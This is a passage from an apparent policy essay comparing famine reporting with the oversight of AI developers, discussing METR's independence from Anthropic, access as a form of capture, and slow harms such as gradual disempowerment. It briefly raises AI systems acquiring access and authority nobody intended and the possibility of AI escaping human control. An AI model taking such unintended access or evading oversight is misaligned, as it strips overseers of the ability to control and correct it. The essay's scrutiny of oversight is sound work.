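Some doubt that the assessors are independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR had disclosed those ties itself, and its record is better than this criticism suggests. It found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion in the company's February 2026 report (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). It agreed that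 the risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

The point about access is harder to answer. Besley and Prat count rationing access to future news as a subtler form of capture than bribery. When Sudan left the IPC, aid agencies and people fleeing the war could still describe conditions there. But if a developer ends an assessor's access, people outside the company have little comparable evidence.

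### Famine and slow harm from AI compared

As AI advances, people's work might gradually lose its value, and people might therefore lose influence over governments, as *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts. AI systems might also slowly acquire access and authority that nobody meant to give them. The table compares these slow harms with famine on the conditions Sen's argument needs and on who controls the reporting.

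| | Famine | Slow harm from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Emaciated people and a sharp rise in deaths | Often no crisis, and for some harms no agreed measure |
| Blame | A government that fails to send relief | Divided among developers, employers and governments |
| Remedy | Food, wages and medicine within weeks | Disputed, and costly for whoever acts first |
| Victims' power | Usually a small and poor minority | Possibly most voters, but with declining economic leverage |
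| Independence of the channel | Reporters and aid agencies, if the government lets them in | Developers hold much of the evidence and run some of the channels |

Slow harm from AI may be easier to see than the table implies. Many countries publish employment and wage figures every month or quarter, while India waits years between nutrition surveys. Software also keeps logs, and there is no similar record of a household going hungry. Sudden incidents can also draw attention to a slower problem. Altman's promise followed the attack on Hugging Face, and Cotra reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some training to improve safety after the recent incidents. But wage figures do not show whether AI caused a fall, and a gradual loss of influence may never produce an incident.

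Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and their leaders are well known, so it is easier to hold them responsible for a dangerous system than to hold any one official responsible for a stunted child. Responsibility for lost jobs is harder to assign, because thousands of employers each make a small and reasonable decision.

Some remedies already exist. A government could pay people whose work AI had replaced, as Maharashtra paid labourers who lost work to the drought, and a developer can stop training a system that misbehaves. But a company or country that slows down may fall behind rivals that don't, a risk Maharashtra didn't face from neighbouring states when it fed its people. Payments to displaced workers would also have to continue if the value of work fell permanently, whereas drought relief can stop when the drought ends.

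AI compares most favourably with famine in the power of its victims. Famine victims depend on other people's votes, whereas job losses from AI could reach lawyers, programmers and civil servants, who vote, organise and know how to get into the news. They would have the most leverage early on, while employers and the state still needed them, but that is also when a slow harm is hardest to see.

The best reply to the worry about independence is that capture is rarely complete. Developers compete, reporters still talk to employees, and METR has published conclusions that Anthropic did not share. Companies have also pledged to work with independent auditors in what Anthropic calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Dimbleby's film and Canal N show how much a single uncontrolled source can do, but both had pictures that anyone could understand. Cotra warns that there are no settled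 methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control. An assessor who raised the alarm would therefore be offering an expert judgement, perhaps with the supporting evidence redacted, and the developer could answer with its own experts.
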